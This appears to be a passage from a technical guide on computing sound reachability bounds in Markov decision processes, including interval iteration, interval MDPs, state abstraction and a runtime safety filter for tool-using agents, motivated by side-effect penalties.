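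*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) makes the chain more misleading by adding an action that jumps straight to one of the two ends with equal probability. The largest probability of reaching the target is then 2/3 and the smallest is 1/3. For 20-step corridors, ordinary value iteration in Storm and mcsta, two programs for analysing such models, gave 0.500 for the largest and 0.247 for the smallest. Jumping gives the start state a value of 0.5 almost at once, and later improvements are too small to exceed the stopping rule's threshold.

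The upper bound can fail in a much smaller model. Suppose that in one state the agent can either wait, which changes nothing, or make a single attempt, which reaches the target with probability 0.5 and otherwise fails permanently. The true reachability is 0.5. A sweep replaces the upper bound U at this state with max(U, 0.5), so a bound that starts at 1 stays at 1. Every number from 0.5 to 1 solves V = max(V, 0.5), and iteration from above stops at the largest solution.

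With γ = 0.99, a sweep replaces U with 0.99 · max(U, 0.5), so waiting lowers the bound by 1% per sweep. The bound is still 0.4998 after 69 sweeps and reaches the true discounted value of 0.495 after 70. At the laboratory robot's discount, reaching the true value takes about 28,800 sweeps.

The waiting state also shows why the lower-bound half of the one-update test needs an extra condition at γ = 1. An update leaves a guess of 0.9 unchanged, so the guess passes the test although the truth is 0.5. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore require a whole number for every state with a positive claimed bound, with 0 at the target. Each such state must have an action that satisfies two conditions:

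- The expected claimed bound after the action is at least the state's own claimed bound.
- At least one possible outcome of the action has a smaller number than the state.

If the claimed bound is 0.9, only waiting satisfies the first condition, and waiting leaves the bound at 0.9, whereas the attempt satisfies both conditions if the claimed bound is 0.5. An agent that follows actions satisfying both conditions has some chance of reaching the target whenever its claimed bound is positive, so it cannot postpone the outcome forever.

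### States with reachability exactly 0 or 1

A program can determine the reachability of many states before doing any arithmetic, just from knowing which transitions are possible. The backward search from the previous section finds the states with reachability 0.

Finding the states with reachability 1 takes a repeated search:

1. Let A contain every state.
2. Let B contain only the target. Add any state that has an action whose outcomes all lie in A, with at least one of them in B. Continue until there is nothing left to add.
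3. If B equals A, stop. Otherwise, replace A with B and return to step 2.

From every state in the final set, the agent can stay inside the set and always has some chance of moving closer to the target, so it eventually arrives with probability 1.

In the glass model with "shelf" as the target, the first search finds the table and the shelf, so the broken state drops out of A. In the second search, *fast* is excluded because it can break the glass, but *slow* still leads from the table to the shelf or back to the table. A therefore stays the same, and the table's reachability is 1. Without *slow*, the second search would find only the shelf, showing that the table's reachability was below 1 (it would be 0.9).

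On the jammed shelf, where *slow* works one time in a million, the graph analysis still immediately gives exactly 1. Value iteration from below would need 6.9 million sweeps to get within 0.001. In a deterministic model, every undiscounted reachability probability is 0 or 1, so the backward search alone is enough.

### Finding and collapsing end components

The upper bound gets stuck because of end components, sets of states where the agent can stay forever and keep visiting every member. The waiting state is an end component by itself. If a robot can walk around a room without disturbing anything, all of its positions with the same arrangement of objects belong to one end component. Models of side effects therefore usually contain many end components.

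Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, describe a standard way to find the largest ones:

1. Start with the whole model as one candidate set.
2. Delete every action that has a possible outcome outside the candidate set.
3. Use the remaining actions to split the candidate into groups whose members can all reach one another.
4. If there is only one group, record it as an end component. Otherwise, treat each group as a new candidate and return to step 2.

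A state left with no actions forms a trivial component that needs no collapsing. The second deletion matters because once a set is split, an action that stayed inside it may lead from one part to another.

To collapse an end component, the program replaces it with a single state. It keeps every action that can lead outside and drops those that always stay inside. If no actions remain, the agent can never leave, and the new state's reachability is 0 unless the component contains the target. In the waiting example, the collapse removes *wait*, and the next sweep lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.5.

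Collapsing does not change undiscounted reachability, because the agent can get from any member to any other with probability 1. If the best exit is at the far side of the room, the agent can walk there first without lowering the value when γ = 1. With a discount, the walk lowers the value, so collapsing would give wrong results.

A program that explores only part of the model can collapse components as it finds them. Ashok and colleagues do this periodically for the states their simulations have visited.

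### What carries over from one target to the next

The end components depend on the model's actions and transitions, not on the target, so the program needs to find and collapse them only once. Collapsing them also reduces the number of targets. An agent that enters an end component C can reach any state y in C with probability 1, and it must enter C to reach y. All states in C therefore have the same undiscounted reachability from any given starting state, so the program needs only one optimisation for all of them.

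Suppose the 10,000 states of the earlier model combine 100 robot positions with 100 arrangements of fragile objects. If the robot can walk freely within each arrangement but cannot undo any damage, there are 100 end components. Relative reachability then takes at most 100 optimisations instead of 10,000, and each one runs on a model with 100 states. The penalty is still an average over all the original states, so each component's drop gets a weight of 100.

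The graph analysis and the numerical bounds depend on the target, so the program must redo both for each component. Each state that is in no end component, such as one where a vase is falling, needs its own optimisation.

The calculation is even easier when damage is permanent. The only loops in the collapsed model are then actions that may lead back to the same state, so the program can compute exact values in one pass, working backwards from the most damaged arrangements. If an action returns to the same state with probability q, the program divides the rest of its expected value by 1 − q to account for the repeats. In the glass model with "shelf" as the target, *slow* has value 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 and *fast* has value 0.9. With "broken" as the target, *slow* has value 0 and *fast* has value 0.1.

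Repairs can create larger loops if they sometimes fail, for example when an agent tries to fix a vase and doesn't always succeed. The program can still group the states that lie on common loops, order the groups and solve them from last to first, using the bounds from later groups to bound earlier ones. It needs an iterative method within each group.

### Interval iteration

Interval iteration runs the two-sided method from the previous section with γ = 1 on the collapsed model. Both bounds must now start at 0 in states with reachability 0, because sweeps would otherwise leave the upper bound at 1 there.

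Haddad and Monmege prove that the gap closes. After the collapse, every policy eventually brings the agent to the target or to a state from which it cannot reach the target. The gap after k sweeps is at most the largest probability, over policies, that the agent has reached neither within k steps.

Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025), in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*, give a machine-checked proof of the resulting limit. Let η be the smallest positive transition probability, and let I be a number of steps within which every policy has some chance of finishing from every state. That chance is at least η^I, so after m · I sweeps the gap is at most

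(1 − η^I)^m.

For the two 20-step corridors, η is 1/2 and I is 20. The formula guarantees a gap of 0.001 after 145 million sweeps, but about 10.9 million are actually enough. The formula overestimates the number of sweeps by too much to predict running times, but the program can decide when to stop without it by comparing the two bounds directly.

### Sound value iteration

Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, get tighter bounds by tracking how much probability is still undecided. For a fixed policy, let x(s) be the probability of reaching the target from s within k steps. Let y(s) be the probability that after k steps the agent has neither reached the target nor entered a state with reachability 0. If every undecided state has a value between l and u, the true value at s lies between

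x(s) + y(s) · l and x(s) + y(s) · u.

The same numbers give l and u. If v is the highest value of any undecided state, that state satisfies v ≤ x + y · v, so v ≤ x/(1 − y). The largest ratio x/(1 − y) over all undecided states is therefore an upper bound on all their values, and the smallest is a lower bound.

In one of their examples, the agent has to pass two stages, each of which succeeds one time in a hundred. It then reaches the target with probability 0.3, fails for good with probability 0.1 and otherwise starts again. Three sweeps give the following values:

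| State | Reached the target, x | Still undecided, y | x/(1 − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.00003 | 0.99996 | 0.75 |
| After the first stage | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.75 |
| After the second stage | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.75 |

All three ratios are equal, so the true value is exactly 0.75, although almost all the probability at the start is still undecided. For a version with a second, worse action at the start, ordinary value iteration with a threshold of one in a million returned 0.7248. Interval iteration was correct but took roughly 300,000 iterations.

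When the agent has a choice of actions, the best action can depend on u, which makes the upper bound harder to update. The procedure becomes:

1. Set x to 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere. Set y to 1 in undecided states and 0 elsewhere. Start with l = 0, u = 1 and a safety threshold d = 0.
2. In each undecided state, choose the action with the highest expected value of x + u · y, using the numbers from the previous sweep. Replace x and y with their expected values under that action.
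3. Compare the chosen action a with each rejected action b. If a has the higher expected y, compute (x_b − x_a)/(y_a − y_b) from the expected values. Below this value of u, b would have been the better choice. Raise d to the largest such number found so far.
4. Once y is below 1 in every undecided state, raise l to the smallest ratio x/(1 − y) if that is higher. Lower u to the larger of d and the largest ratio, if that is lower.
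5. Stop when y(s) · (u − l) is small enough in the states of interest.

The threshold d is essential for soundness. In another example by Quatmann and Katoen, the ratios alone would give an upper bound of 0.29 after two sweeps, although the true value is 0.5. The threshold in this example is 0.75, so u never falls below 0.75. The bounds still converge to 0.5 because the undecided probability y shrinks towards zero.

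Starting with u = 1 also matters because the published pseudocode starts from infinity and at first compares actions only by y. If one action leads straight to the target and another straight to failure, both have y = 0, so the program may choose the one that leads to failure and return 0 instead of 1. Kohlen and colleagues report an omission in the pseudocode that shows up on only one of 78 benchmark models, so ordinary testing could easily miss such an error.

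The method saves little when the ratios differ widely between states. In the two-corridor chain, an agent one step from the target and an agent one step from the trap have very different chances of reaching the target, and l and u stay far apart until most runs have ended. Reaching a gap of 0.001 at the start takes about 9.8 million sweeps, compared with 10.9 million for interval iteration.

### Optimistic value iteration

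Ordinary value iteration often gets close to the true value without being able to prove it. Optimistic value iteration, from Hartmanns and Kaminski, uses its result to guess an upper bound and then tries to verify the guess:

1. Run value iteration from below until the changes are smaller than a chosen threshold.
2. Add the desired gap to every value, without going above 1, and use the result as a candidate upper bound.
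3. Sweep the lower bound and the candidate together. If a sweep raises no entry of the candidate, the one-update test proves that it is an upper bound. Stop once the gap is small enough.
4. If a sweep lowers no entry and raises at least one, or if the candidate falls below the lower bound anywhere, discard the candidate. Reduce the threshold and return to step 1.

If some entries rise and others fall, the program keeps sweeping, because the candidate may still become provable.

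In the five-state example from the first section, where the true value is 0.5, the first phase stops at 0.42. Adding 0.05 gives a candidate of 0.47. The program rejects this candidate because the next sweep raises it to 0.476. With a smaller threshold, the first phase continues to 0.4738 and the candidate is 0.5238. The next sweep lowers this to 0.5190 and raises no other entry, which proves that the true value lies between 0.4790 and 0.5190.

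The proof does not require collapsing. In the waiting example, the lower bound reaches 0.5 after one sweep. A candidate of 0.501 then stays at 0.501, which proves that it is an upper bound. End components can still prevent the algorithm from finishing, because the candidate may keep rising towards a wrong solution. Hartmanns and Kaminski add that the algorithm might run forever even without end components, if every candidate is a correct bound but never passes the test. They saw this only in artificial examples. A cautious implementation could switch to interval iteration on the collapsed model after a set number of failed candidates, keeping its current lower bound.

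### How the methods compare

Each new method looked better than its predecessors in the paper that introduced it. Quatmann and Katoen compared their method, sound value iteration, with interval iteration on 130 combinations of model and property. Sound value iteration needed fewer iterations on almost all of them and was about 20% faster on average.

Hartmanns and Kaminski tested optimistic value iteration on 94 combinations, half of them about reachability. In most cases it took less than 50% longer than ordinary value iteration. For reachability, it had no clear advantage over the other two sound methods when each did only the preparation it required. When all three started from the same prepared model and only the numerical work was timed, it was faster on all but six combinations.

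For the 2026 guide, Hartmanns and colleagues ran the methods in both Storm and mcsta on 80 problems, 35 of which concerned reachability, with a limit of 15 minutes each. Ordinary value iteration was the fastest overall but gave wrong answers in both programs. No sound method was clearly the best. Interval iteration and optimistic value iteration in Storm each solved 77 problems, the highest number.

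| Method | Wrong results in Storm | Wrong results in mcsta |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | 5 | 7 |
| Interval iteration | 0 | 12 |
| Sound value iteration | 0 | 13 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 0 | 2 |

Hartmanns and colleagues attribute the errors of the sound methods in mcsta at least partly to bugs in its code for collapsing end components. A proof that an algorithm is sound does not rule out such bugs. Switching between the two programs also changed the running time about as much as switching between methods, which suggests that the earlier rankings depended on the implementations or the choice of models.

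The earlier comparisons also provided little evidence about end components, because the standard benchmark collection contains no models where they matter. The new set has such models, including gridworlds, which are closer to the worlds used in side-effect research. On several of these models, optimistic value iteration finished only when the program collapsed the end components first.

Methods that are exact in theory also have this problem. The linear program from the previous section remains valid at γ = 1 and needs no collapsing, because its solution is the smallest upper bound. But on the corridors with the jump action, every solver using ordinary computer arithmetic returned about 0.5 instead of 2/3 once the corridors were long enough. The first solver failed beyond 18 steps and the last beyond 34. Policy iteration failed beyond 20 steps. Storm's exact arithmetic gave correct results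 but took longer.

For a side-effect penalty, interval iteration on the collapsed model seems the best default. Published comparisons include the time for collapsing the model in every problem's total, but for a penalty that time can be shared across all the targets. Interval iteration is also the simplest of the three methods to implement, and in exact arithmetic it always finishes. Sound value iteration has the same guarantee and is worth trying where interval iteration is slow.

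### Computing at γ = 1 or just below it

Setting γ to 0.999999 and using the discounted methods gives tight bounds on the discounted value, which can be far from the probability of ever reaching the target. For the two 20-step corridors, this reduces the number of sweeps needed for a gap of 0.001 from 10.9 million to 4.2 million, but the discounted value is 0.194, while the probability of ever reaching the target is 0.5.

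Discounted reachability is a lower bound on undiscounted reachability, so if the discounted value is at least 0.95, the agent can reach the target with probability at least 0.95. The target may still be within reach when the discounted value is low, as in the jammed shelf example.

To get an upper bound from a discounted value, one needs to know something about time. Let p be the undiscounted reachability, and suppose that a policy achieving p takes at most L steps on average in its successful runs. The average of γ^N over those runs is at least γ^L, because γ^N is a convex function of N. It follows that R ≥ p · γ^L, and therefore

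p ≤ R/γ^L.

With γ = 0.999, L = 100 and a discounted value of 0.3, the undiscounted reachability p is at most 0.332. If every run ends after H steps, L can be H. Without such a limit, finding L is an undiscounted problem too and may be no easier than bounding p directly.

A discounted lower bound is enough to show that an option remains available, and it also takes delay into account. The designer needs an upper bound at γ = 1 to show that an option has become permanently less likely. If the option is gone completely, the backward search proves it without any sweeps.

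## Computing bounds when transition probabilities are known only as ranges

Every method so far needs an exact number for each transition probability. But a modeller may know only that *slow* gets the glass onto the shelf between 40% and 60% of the time. With a small change, value iteration produces bounds that hold for all the probabilities such ranges allow.

### What the bounds enclose

An interval MDP lists states and actions as before, but gives each transition a lowest and a highest probability. For each state and action, the transition probabilities can take any values that lie within their ranges and add up to 1. Choosing one such set of values for every state and action gives an ordinary MDP. If the ranges are right, the true model is one of these MDPs, and the aim is to find lower and upper bounds on the target's reachability that hold for all of them.

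The lower bound is the guaranteed value, the most the agent can achieve if the probabilities turn out as badly as possible for its policy. The upper bound is the best-case value, the most it can achieve if they turn out as well as possible. The true optimal value lies between the two. A policy that attains the guaranteed value does at least that well in the true model, so the optimal value can't be lower. It also can't exceed the best-case value, which is a maximum over all policies and all allowed probabilities, including the true ones.

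When γ < 1, no narrower interval would be sound. The guaranteed value G satisfies the usual recursion with the worst probabilities filled in. Those probabilities form an allowed MDP, so G is the exact optimal value of that MDP. The best-case value is the exact optimal value of another allowed MDP. The bounds are therefore the same whether the unknown probabilities stay fixed or change within their ranges from one visit to the next.

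All this assumes that the probabilities for one state and action don't restrict those for another. Grand-Clément presents this assumption, called (s,a)-rectangularity, as one of those that let the usual fixed-point algorithms carry over. When it fails, the bounds stay sound but can be wider than necessary. Suppose reaching a target takes two steps, the first succeeds with probability p, the second with probability 1 − p, and any failure is final. If p lies between 0.4 and 0.6, the undiscounted reachability lies between 0.24 and 0.25, but an interval MDP treats the two probabilities as unrelated and gives 0.16 to 0.36. A similar loss of precision arises when a penalty subtracts two reachabilities that depend on the same unknown model, which a later section discusses.

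### One sweep with ranges

To update a state, the program does the following for each action:

1. Sort the possible next states by their current value.
2. Give each next state its lowest probability.
3. Hand out the remaining probability, filling each state up to its highest probability before moving to the next. Start with the lowest-valued state for the lower bound and with the highest-valued state for the upper bound.
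4. Compute the expected value under these probabilities and multiply it by γ.

The new value of the state is the largest result over its actions, as in ordinary value iteration.

Suppose *fast* moves the glass to the shelf with probability 0.7 to 0.9, leaves it on the table with probability 0.05 to 0.2, and breaks it with probability 0.05 to 0.2. The current values are 1 for the shelf, 0.8 for the table and 0 for broken. The lowest probabilities add up to 0.8, which leaves 0.2 to distribute among the three outcomes.

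| Next state | Value | Range | Worst probabilities | Best probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelf | 1 | 0.7–0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Table | 0.8 | 0.05–0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Broken | 0 | 0.05–0.2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Expected value | | | 0.78 | 0.94 |

(In a real run the lower and upper bounds have their own current values, so the program sorts separately for each.)

The method finds the true minimum because moving probability from a higher-valued state to a lower-valued one is the only way to reduce the expectation, and step 3 leaves no such move. *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) traces the method to work on interval MDPs from 2000.

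Sorting k next states takes on the order of k log k operations, compared with k for an ordinary update. In the 10,000-state model, where each action has two outcomes, sorting takes a single comparison, so a sweep takes little longer than before. The number of sweeps also hardly changes. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) restates the theorem that the worst-case update shrinks differences by a factor of γ, and the same holds for the best-case update. After 688 sweeps at γ = 0.99, the lower run is within 0.001 of the guaranteed value and the upper run is within 0.001 of the best-case value.

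Both runs are sound from the first sweep, by the same order-preserving argument as for exact probabilities. The only new step is that, for any vector, the true model's update lies between the worst-case and best-case updates. The lower run therefore never rises above the true reachability, and the upper run never falls below it.

The one-update test also works with ranges. When γ < 1, a candidate vector is an upper bound in every allowed model if the best-case update raises none of its entries. The single-run shortcut for auxiliary rewards does not carry over, because with ranges the two sequences use different probabilities, so the program has to run both.

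### The retry model with an uncertain chance of success

Suppose each attempt in the retry model succeeds with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and γ = 0.9. Since the target y always has a higher value than x, the lower run uses 0.4 and the upper run uses 0.6. The lower run's update is 0.9 × (0.4 + 0.6v), and the upper run's is 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4v).

| Sweeps | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
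| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.5544 | 0.864 |
| 3 | 0.6594 | 0.8510 |
| 9 | 0.7796 | 0.8438 |
| Limit | 0.7826 | 0.8438 |

The discounted reachability therefore lies between about 0.783 and 0.844. Models at both ends of the range are still possible, so closing the remaining gap of 0.061 requires better knowledge of the success probability, not more sweeps.

The undiscounted reachability is exactly 1 throughout the range, since repeated attempts with any fixed chance of success eventually succeed. The uncertainty affects only how long the agent waits, and matters less as γ approaches 1. At the laboratory robot's discount, the bounds are 0.99994 and 0.99996.

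When an action's failure is final, the uncertainty in its value does not vanish as γ approaches 1. If *fast* succeeds with probability 0.85 to 0.95 and otherwise breaks the glass, its value is uncertain by about 0.1 at every γ near 1. The probability ranges for such actions are worth narrowing first, and they are also the ones that matter for irreversible side effects.

### Ranges that include zero

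If the range in the retry model starts at 0 instead of 0.4, it includes a model in which attempts never succeed, so the lower bound is 0 with or without a discount. At γ = 1, the lower bound jumps from exactly 1 to 0 when the lowest probability changes from one in a million to 0. At γ = 0.9 there is no jump, because the lower bound is already down to 0.000009 at one in a million.

*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls an interval MDP stable if every transition either is impossible or has a lowest probability above 0. All allowed models then have the same transitions, so the graph searches and end components are also the same, and the undiscounted methods from the previous section still apply.

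In an unstable model, the graph searches need more care:

- To prove that a target is out of reach, the backward search has to follow every transition whose highest probability is above 0. A state that this search misses has reachability 0 in every allowed model.
- To prove that reachability is 1, the repeated search can add a state only if the ranges force some probability into the set B. It is not enough that an outcome in B is possible.

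A range that includes 0 can also keep the upper bound from converging to the true value when γ = 1. Suppose an action leads from x to w with probability between 0 and 1 and otherwise stays at x, and that from w the agent reaches the target or fails for good with equal probability. The best-case value at x is 0.5. But an upper bound that starts at 1 at x stays at 1, because the best-case update puts all the probability on staying at x, where the bound is 1, instead of moving to w, where it is 0.5. Including 0 in the range has the same effect as adding an action that waits at x. If the lowest probability of moving to w were 0.01, the bound would fall towards 0.5.

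Collapsing end components removes ordinary waiting actions, but Meggendorfer and colleagues warn that it is not valid for the guaranteed value when the ranges allow a transition to have probability zero. Unfavourable probabilities may then lock the agent into one part of an end component, so the component's states can have different values. Their main algorithm therefore requires each action's possible outcomes to be certain, even if their probabilities are not. For models that do not meet this requirement, they offer a separate method when the agent maximizes total reward. For some other objectives, the program may have to go through every combination of possible outcomes, which can take exponential time.

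### An upper value multiplied by a factor below one

Bahmani and colleagues handle stuck upper bounds in stable models at γ = 1 differently. Their algorithm, which computes the guaranteed value, first finds the states with reachability exactly 0 or 1 and fixes their values. It then iterates a lower value from 0 and an upper value from 1, using the worst probabilities for each, and multiplies every upper update by a factor α slightly below 1. It stops when the upper value is at or below the lower value in every state, and returns the lower value.

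The paper's appendix shows that the upper value converges from above to reachability discounted by α, with steps counted until success is certain, so it is an upper bound on that discounted value at every sweep. It is an upper bound on the undiscounted value only for some number of early sweeps, and nothing in the run indicates when they end. When the algorithm stops, the upper value is at or below the lower value, which is at or below the true undiscounted value, so the upper value is too low unless all three are equal.

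In the waiting state from the previous section, the true probability is 0.5, and the lower value reaches it after one sweep. With α = 0.99, the upper value is 0.505 after 68 sweeps and 0.4998 after 69, when the algorithm stops and correctly returns 0.5. The result can be much less accurate when success takes a long time. For the chain with two 20-step corridors and α = 0.999999, the two values meet at about 0.29 after about 1.3 million sweeps, although the true probability is 0.5. The returned 0.29 is a sound lower bound, but the closed gap does not show that it is accurate.

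Bahmani and colleagues prove that some factor α brings the result as close to the true value as desired, but choosing it requires knowing how many steps success takes, which is usually unknown. Dividing the upper value after n sweeps by α^n would restore soundness, but the resulting bound is never tighter than one from a run without the factor, so collapsing the end components is better.

Their second algorithm avoids the factor. It fixes one allowed set of probabilities and solves the resulting ordinary MDP with a linear program. It then picks the allowed probabilities that are worst for those values, and repeats both steps until the values stop falling. In exact arithmetic, each round solves one allowed MDP exactly, so its values are upper bounds on the guaranteed value. On a model with 1,600 states, the values settled after about five rounds.

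The reachability in the true model can be as high as the best-case value, so neither of these upper values bounds it. For example, if a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.4 to 0.6 and failure is final, the guaranteed value is 0.4. An upper bound of 0.41 on that value would be correct, but the true reachability could still be 0.6. A side-effect penalty therefore needs the upper run with the best-case probabilities.

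### Where the ranges come from

The ranges can come from an engineer, who might state that a gripper drops between 1% and 5% of glasses. The bounds hold if the true rate is in that range. Ranges can also come from grouping many states into one, as the next section describes, or from counts of the outcomes of the agent's actions.

Counts give ranges only at a chosen level of confidence. By the inequality behind the figure of 18,445 runs in the first section, n independent attempts determine a success probability to within

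√(ln(2/δ) / (2n)),

except with probability at most δ. The 10,000-state model has 50,000 pairs of state and action. For all their ranges to be right at once with 95% confidence, each may fail with probability at most 0.05/50,000, or one in a million. A range of plus or minus 0.01 then takes about 72,500 attempts per pair. That is only four times as many as for a single range, but it comes to 3.6 billion in total.

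The bounds hold with high probability, and a single confidence level covers all of them. If every range contains the true transition probability, the bounds for every target and starting state are correct. At a 95% confidence level, the chance that any bound is wrong is therefore at most 5%, however many targets there are. Separate 95% intervals for each target would not guarantee this.

Narrow ranges can still produce wide bounds when uncertainty accumulates over many steps. Suppose a target is 100 steps away and each step ends in permanent failure with a probability between 0 and 0.02. At γ = 0.99, the discounted reachability is between 0.05 and 0.37.

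### Bounds from the logs of tool-using agents

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, October 2026) carries out this whole computation for software agents in which a language model issues tool calls, such as commands to read or delete files. It computes an upper bound on the probability that an agent does irreversible harm within T calls, whichever language model is in control. A filter lists the calls it permits in each state, and one call that hands over to a human is always available.

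The state consists of the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has write permission. The computation has three parts.

Logged outcomes are not independent samples, because how often an agent tries an action depends on what happened earlier. Baheri and Wei therefore fix a number n₀ for each state-action pair before looking at the data, and use exactly the first n₀ recorded outcomes. If there are fewer, they allow every distribution over the possible outcomes. An engineer must list the possible outcomes, and the guarantee fails if the list omits one.

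**Confidence sets.** Instead of a range for each transition, they limit the total distance between the true and the observed distribution, which is the sum of the absolute differences. With k possible outcomes, R pairs and an overall failure probability of δ, the limit is

β = √((2/n₀) · ln((2^k − 2) · R/δ)).

With 4,000 observations, four outcomes, 100 pairs and δ = 0.05, β is about 0.072.

In each sweep, the program moves up to β/2 of the probability from the lowest-valued outcomes to the highest-valued ones, which again takes on the order of k log k operations. It then takes the largest result over the permitted calls. This is the upper run described above, with the harmful states as the target and no discount. If the values start at 1 in the harmful states and 0 elsewhere, T sweeps give the largest probability of harm within T calls that the confidence sets allow. Because the horizon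 is fixed, the program needs no stopping test, and end components cause no problems.

Baheri and Wei first tested this on a grid of 49 cells with a block of nine harmful cells, where the true probabilities were known. With logs of 12,000 episodes and T = 16, the bound for one filter was sound but loose, at 0.072, eight times the exact worst-case risk of 0.009. The bound for the same filter fell from 0.189 with 3,000 episodes to 0.023 with 120,000. They also repeated the procedure on 100 fresh datasets at each of two sizes. The true risk never exceeded the bound, although 95% confidence allows about five failures per hundred datasets.

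A simulated file system shows why the missing data matter. The logs came from a competent agent that never did harm. A comparison method treated the observed frequencies as exact and computed a risk of zero, but a controller that tried to do harm always succeeded. The filter built from the confidence sets blocked the harmful calls because there were too few observations to rule out any possible outcome. It forbade only 4.2% of state-action pairs, and the competent agent still succeeded 99% of the time. Baheri and Wei then ran seven controllers behind the filter, six of them built on language models, for 150 episodes each, and none did harm. Without the filter, the worst did harm in 84.7% of its episodes.

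The weakest point is the assumption that the yes-or-no answers capture everything relevant about the past. If the history can shift the outcome distribution by a total distance of at most η, widening the confidence sets to cover this shift raises the bound by at most Tη/2. For T = 16 and η = 0.01, this maximum increase is 0.08, which is more than the whole bound on the grid. Baheri and Wei offer a statistical test that can reveal dependence on the history but cannot rule it out.

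The study computes an upper bound on the probability of entering one harmful set. Relative reachability requires both upper and lower bounds for every target. The same confidence sets could be used for all targets with no loss of confidence, because they depend only on the logs, but each target would need its own two runs, one for each bound.

### The complexity of exact values

Computing the guaranteed value exactly appears to be harder than solving an ordinary MDP. For a class of models that includes interval MDPs, Pérez studies whether some policy guarantees at least a given discounted value. This problem is in NP, meaning that a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is also at least as hard as deciding who wins a parity game, a type of two-player game on a graph. Whether that can be done in polynomial time was a long-standing open question when Pérez wrote. The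 hardness proof uses actions whose outcomes can have any probability from 0 to 1, so it applies to interval MDPs.

The best-case value is easier to compute, because the agent's actions and the transition probabilities are both chosen to maximise it. Pérez cites earlier work that computes it with linear programs.

For a fixed γ, the difficulty disappears. Pérez proves that robust policy iteration, which evaluates each policy under its worst-case probabilities, then takes polynomial time. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, prove a stronger result for models in which each of an action's probabilities may deviate from its estimate by up to the same amount. For these models, the number of arithmetic operations has a polynomial limit that does not depend on how many digits the probabilities have. An earlier paper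 claimed polynomial time for such models without proof, and Asadi and colleagues show that the technique it cited does not give the result.

These results have limited importance for a side-effect penalty. In any family of hard cases, 1/(1 − γ) must grow faster than every polynomial in the size of the model. At an ordinary discount, value iteration approximates both ends of the interval to within any chosen distance, which is sufficient for computing the penalty.

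Policy iteration may still be faster. Pérez compared it with two-sided value iteration at γ = 0.9 and a precision of one in a million. On a model with 10,000 states, value iteration took 88 minutes and the faster version of policy iteration took just over 5. With 160,000 states, value iteration exceeded the two-hour limit and policy iteration ran out of memory. These models had more complicated uncertainty, which required a linear program for every update, so the times are only weak evidence about interval MDPs, where each update needs only sorting.

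### Software and measured times

PRISM, a widely used program for analysing probabilistic models, handles interval MDPs, as does the package that *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) introduces. Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that both stop when the values change little, which is the unsound rule from the first section. Their own prototype computes lower and upper bounds and stops when the gap is below one in a million. They compared it with PRISM on four models with undiscounted rewards:

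| Model | States (thousands) | PRISM, without guarantee | Meggendorfer and colleagues, with guarantee | Time relative to PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lake_swarm | 20.7 | 68 s | 60 s | 0.9 |
| frozenlake | 22.5 | 25 s | 52 s | 2.1 |
| firewire | 46.9 | 111 s | 78 s | 0.7 |
| brp | 217.2 | 40 s | 88 s | 2.2 |

The sound program took at most about twice as long as the one without a guarantee, and it was faster on two models. Differences in how the programs were written probably explain part of this. The prototype also solved some models with over a million states in under a minute, using distance limits instead of ranges.

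*IntervalMDP.jl* reports that its package runs two to four times as fast as PRISM and another existing tool on a CPU, and orders of magnitude faster on a GPU for large models. The package also supports exact fractions. But it ran out of memory while loading each of the four models above, which Meggendorfer and colleagues attribute to its storing every transition explicitly. For discounted values, the package's stopping rule need not be a problem if the user can set the number of sweeps, because γ^k limits the error remaining after k sweeps.

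The number of transitions can matter more than the number of states. Bahmani and colleagues solved drone models with at most 2,430 states but up to 14.9 million transitions, or about 6,000 per state. Producing the ranges can also take a long time. In *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization*, Riccardi, Badings and colleagues (2026) used a laptop to build interval MDPs from models of continuous motion, and solved them with Storm. Building the MDPs took 6.5 seconds for 441 regions with 21 actions each, and more than 12 minutes for 50,400 regions with five actions each.

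Their results also show that a guarantee can weaken suddenly. In the larger model, a car has to climb out of a valley. Each action stands for a set of engine commands, which makes its outcome less certain. As they enlarged these sets, the guaranteed probability of success fell from 0.991 to 0.987, then 0.964, then 0.744.

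## Grouping states to bound values in large models

Ranges of probabilities also arise when a program shrinks a large model by grouping its states and replacing each group with one abstract state. States in the same group may have different transition probabilities, so each transition between abstract states gets a range wide enough to cover them all. The result is an interval MDP with far fewer states, and bounds computed on it also hold for the large model.

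### From groups to ranges

The construction goes back to Dean, Givan and Leach (2013), in *Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 1997. For groups B and C and an action a, the ends of the range are the minimum and maximum, over all states s in B, of

Σ p(z | s, a), summed over the states z in C.

One pass through the listed transitions is enough to find them. All members of a group must offer the same actions. For an auxiliary reward, the lower run uses the smallest reward among the group's members and the upper run uses the largest.

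In the glass model, suppose the target is "shelf" and the program groups "table" with "broken". *Slow* reaches the shelf with probability 0.5 from the table and 0 from the broken state, so its range is 0 to 0.5. The range for *fast* is 0 to 0.9. At γ = 0.9, the lower run stays at 0. In the upper run, *fast* always works as well as it does from the table, so v = 0.9 × (0.9 + 0.1v), or 0.890. The true values, 0.818 for the table and 0 for the broken state, lie within these bounds.

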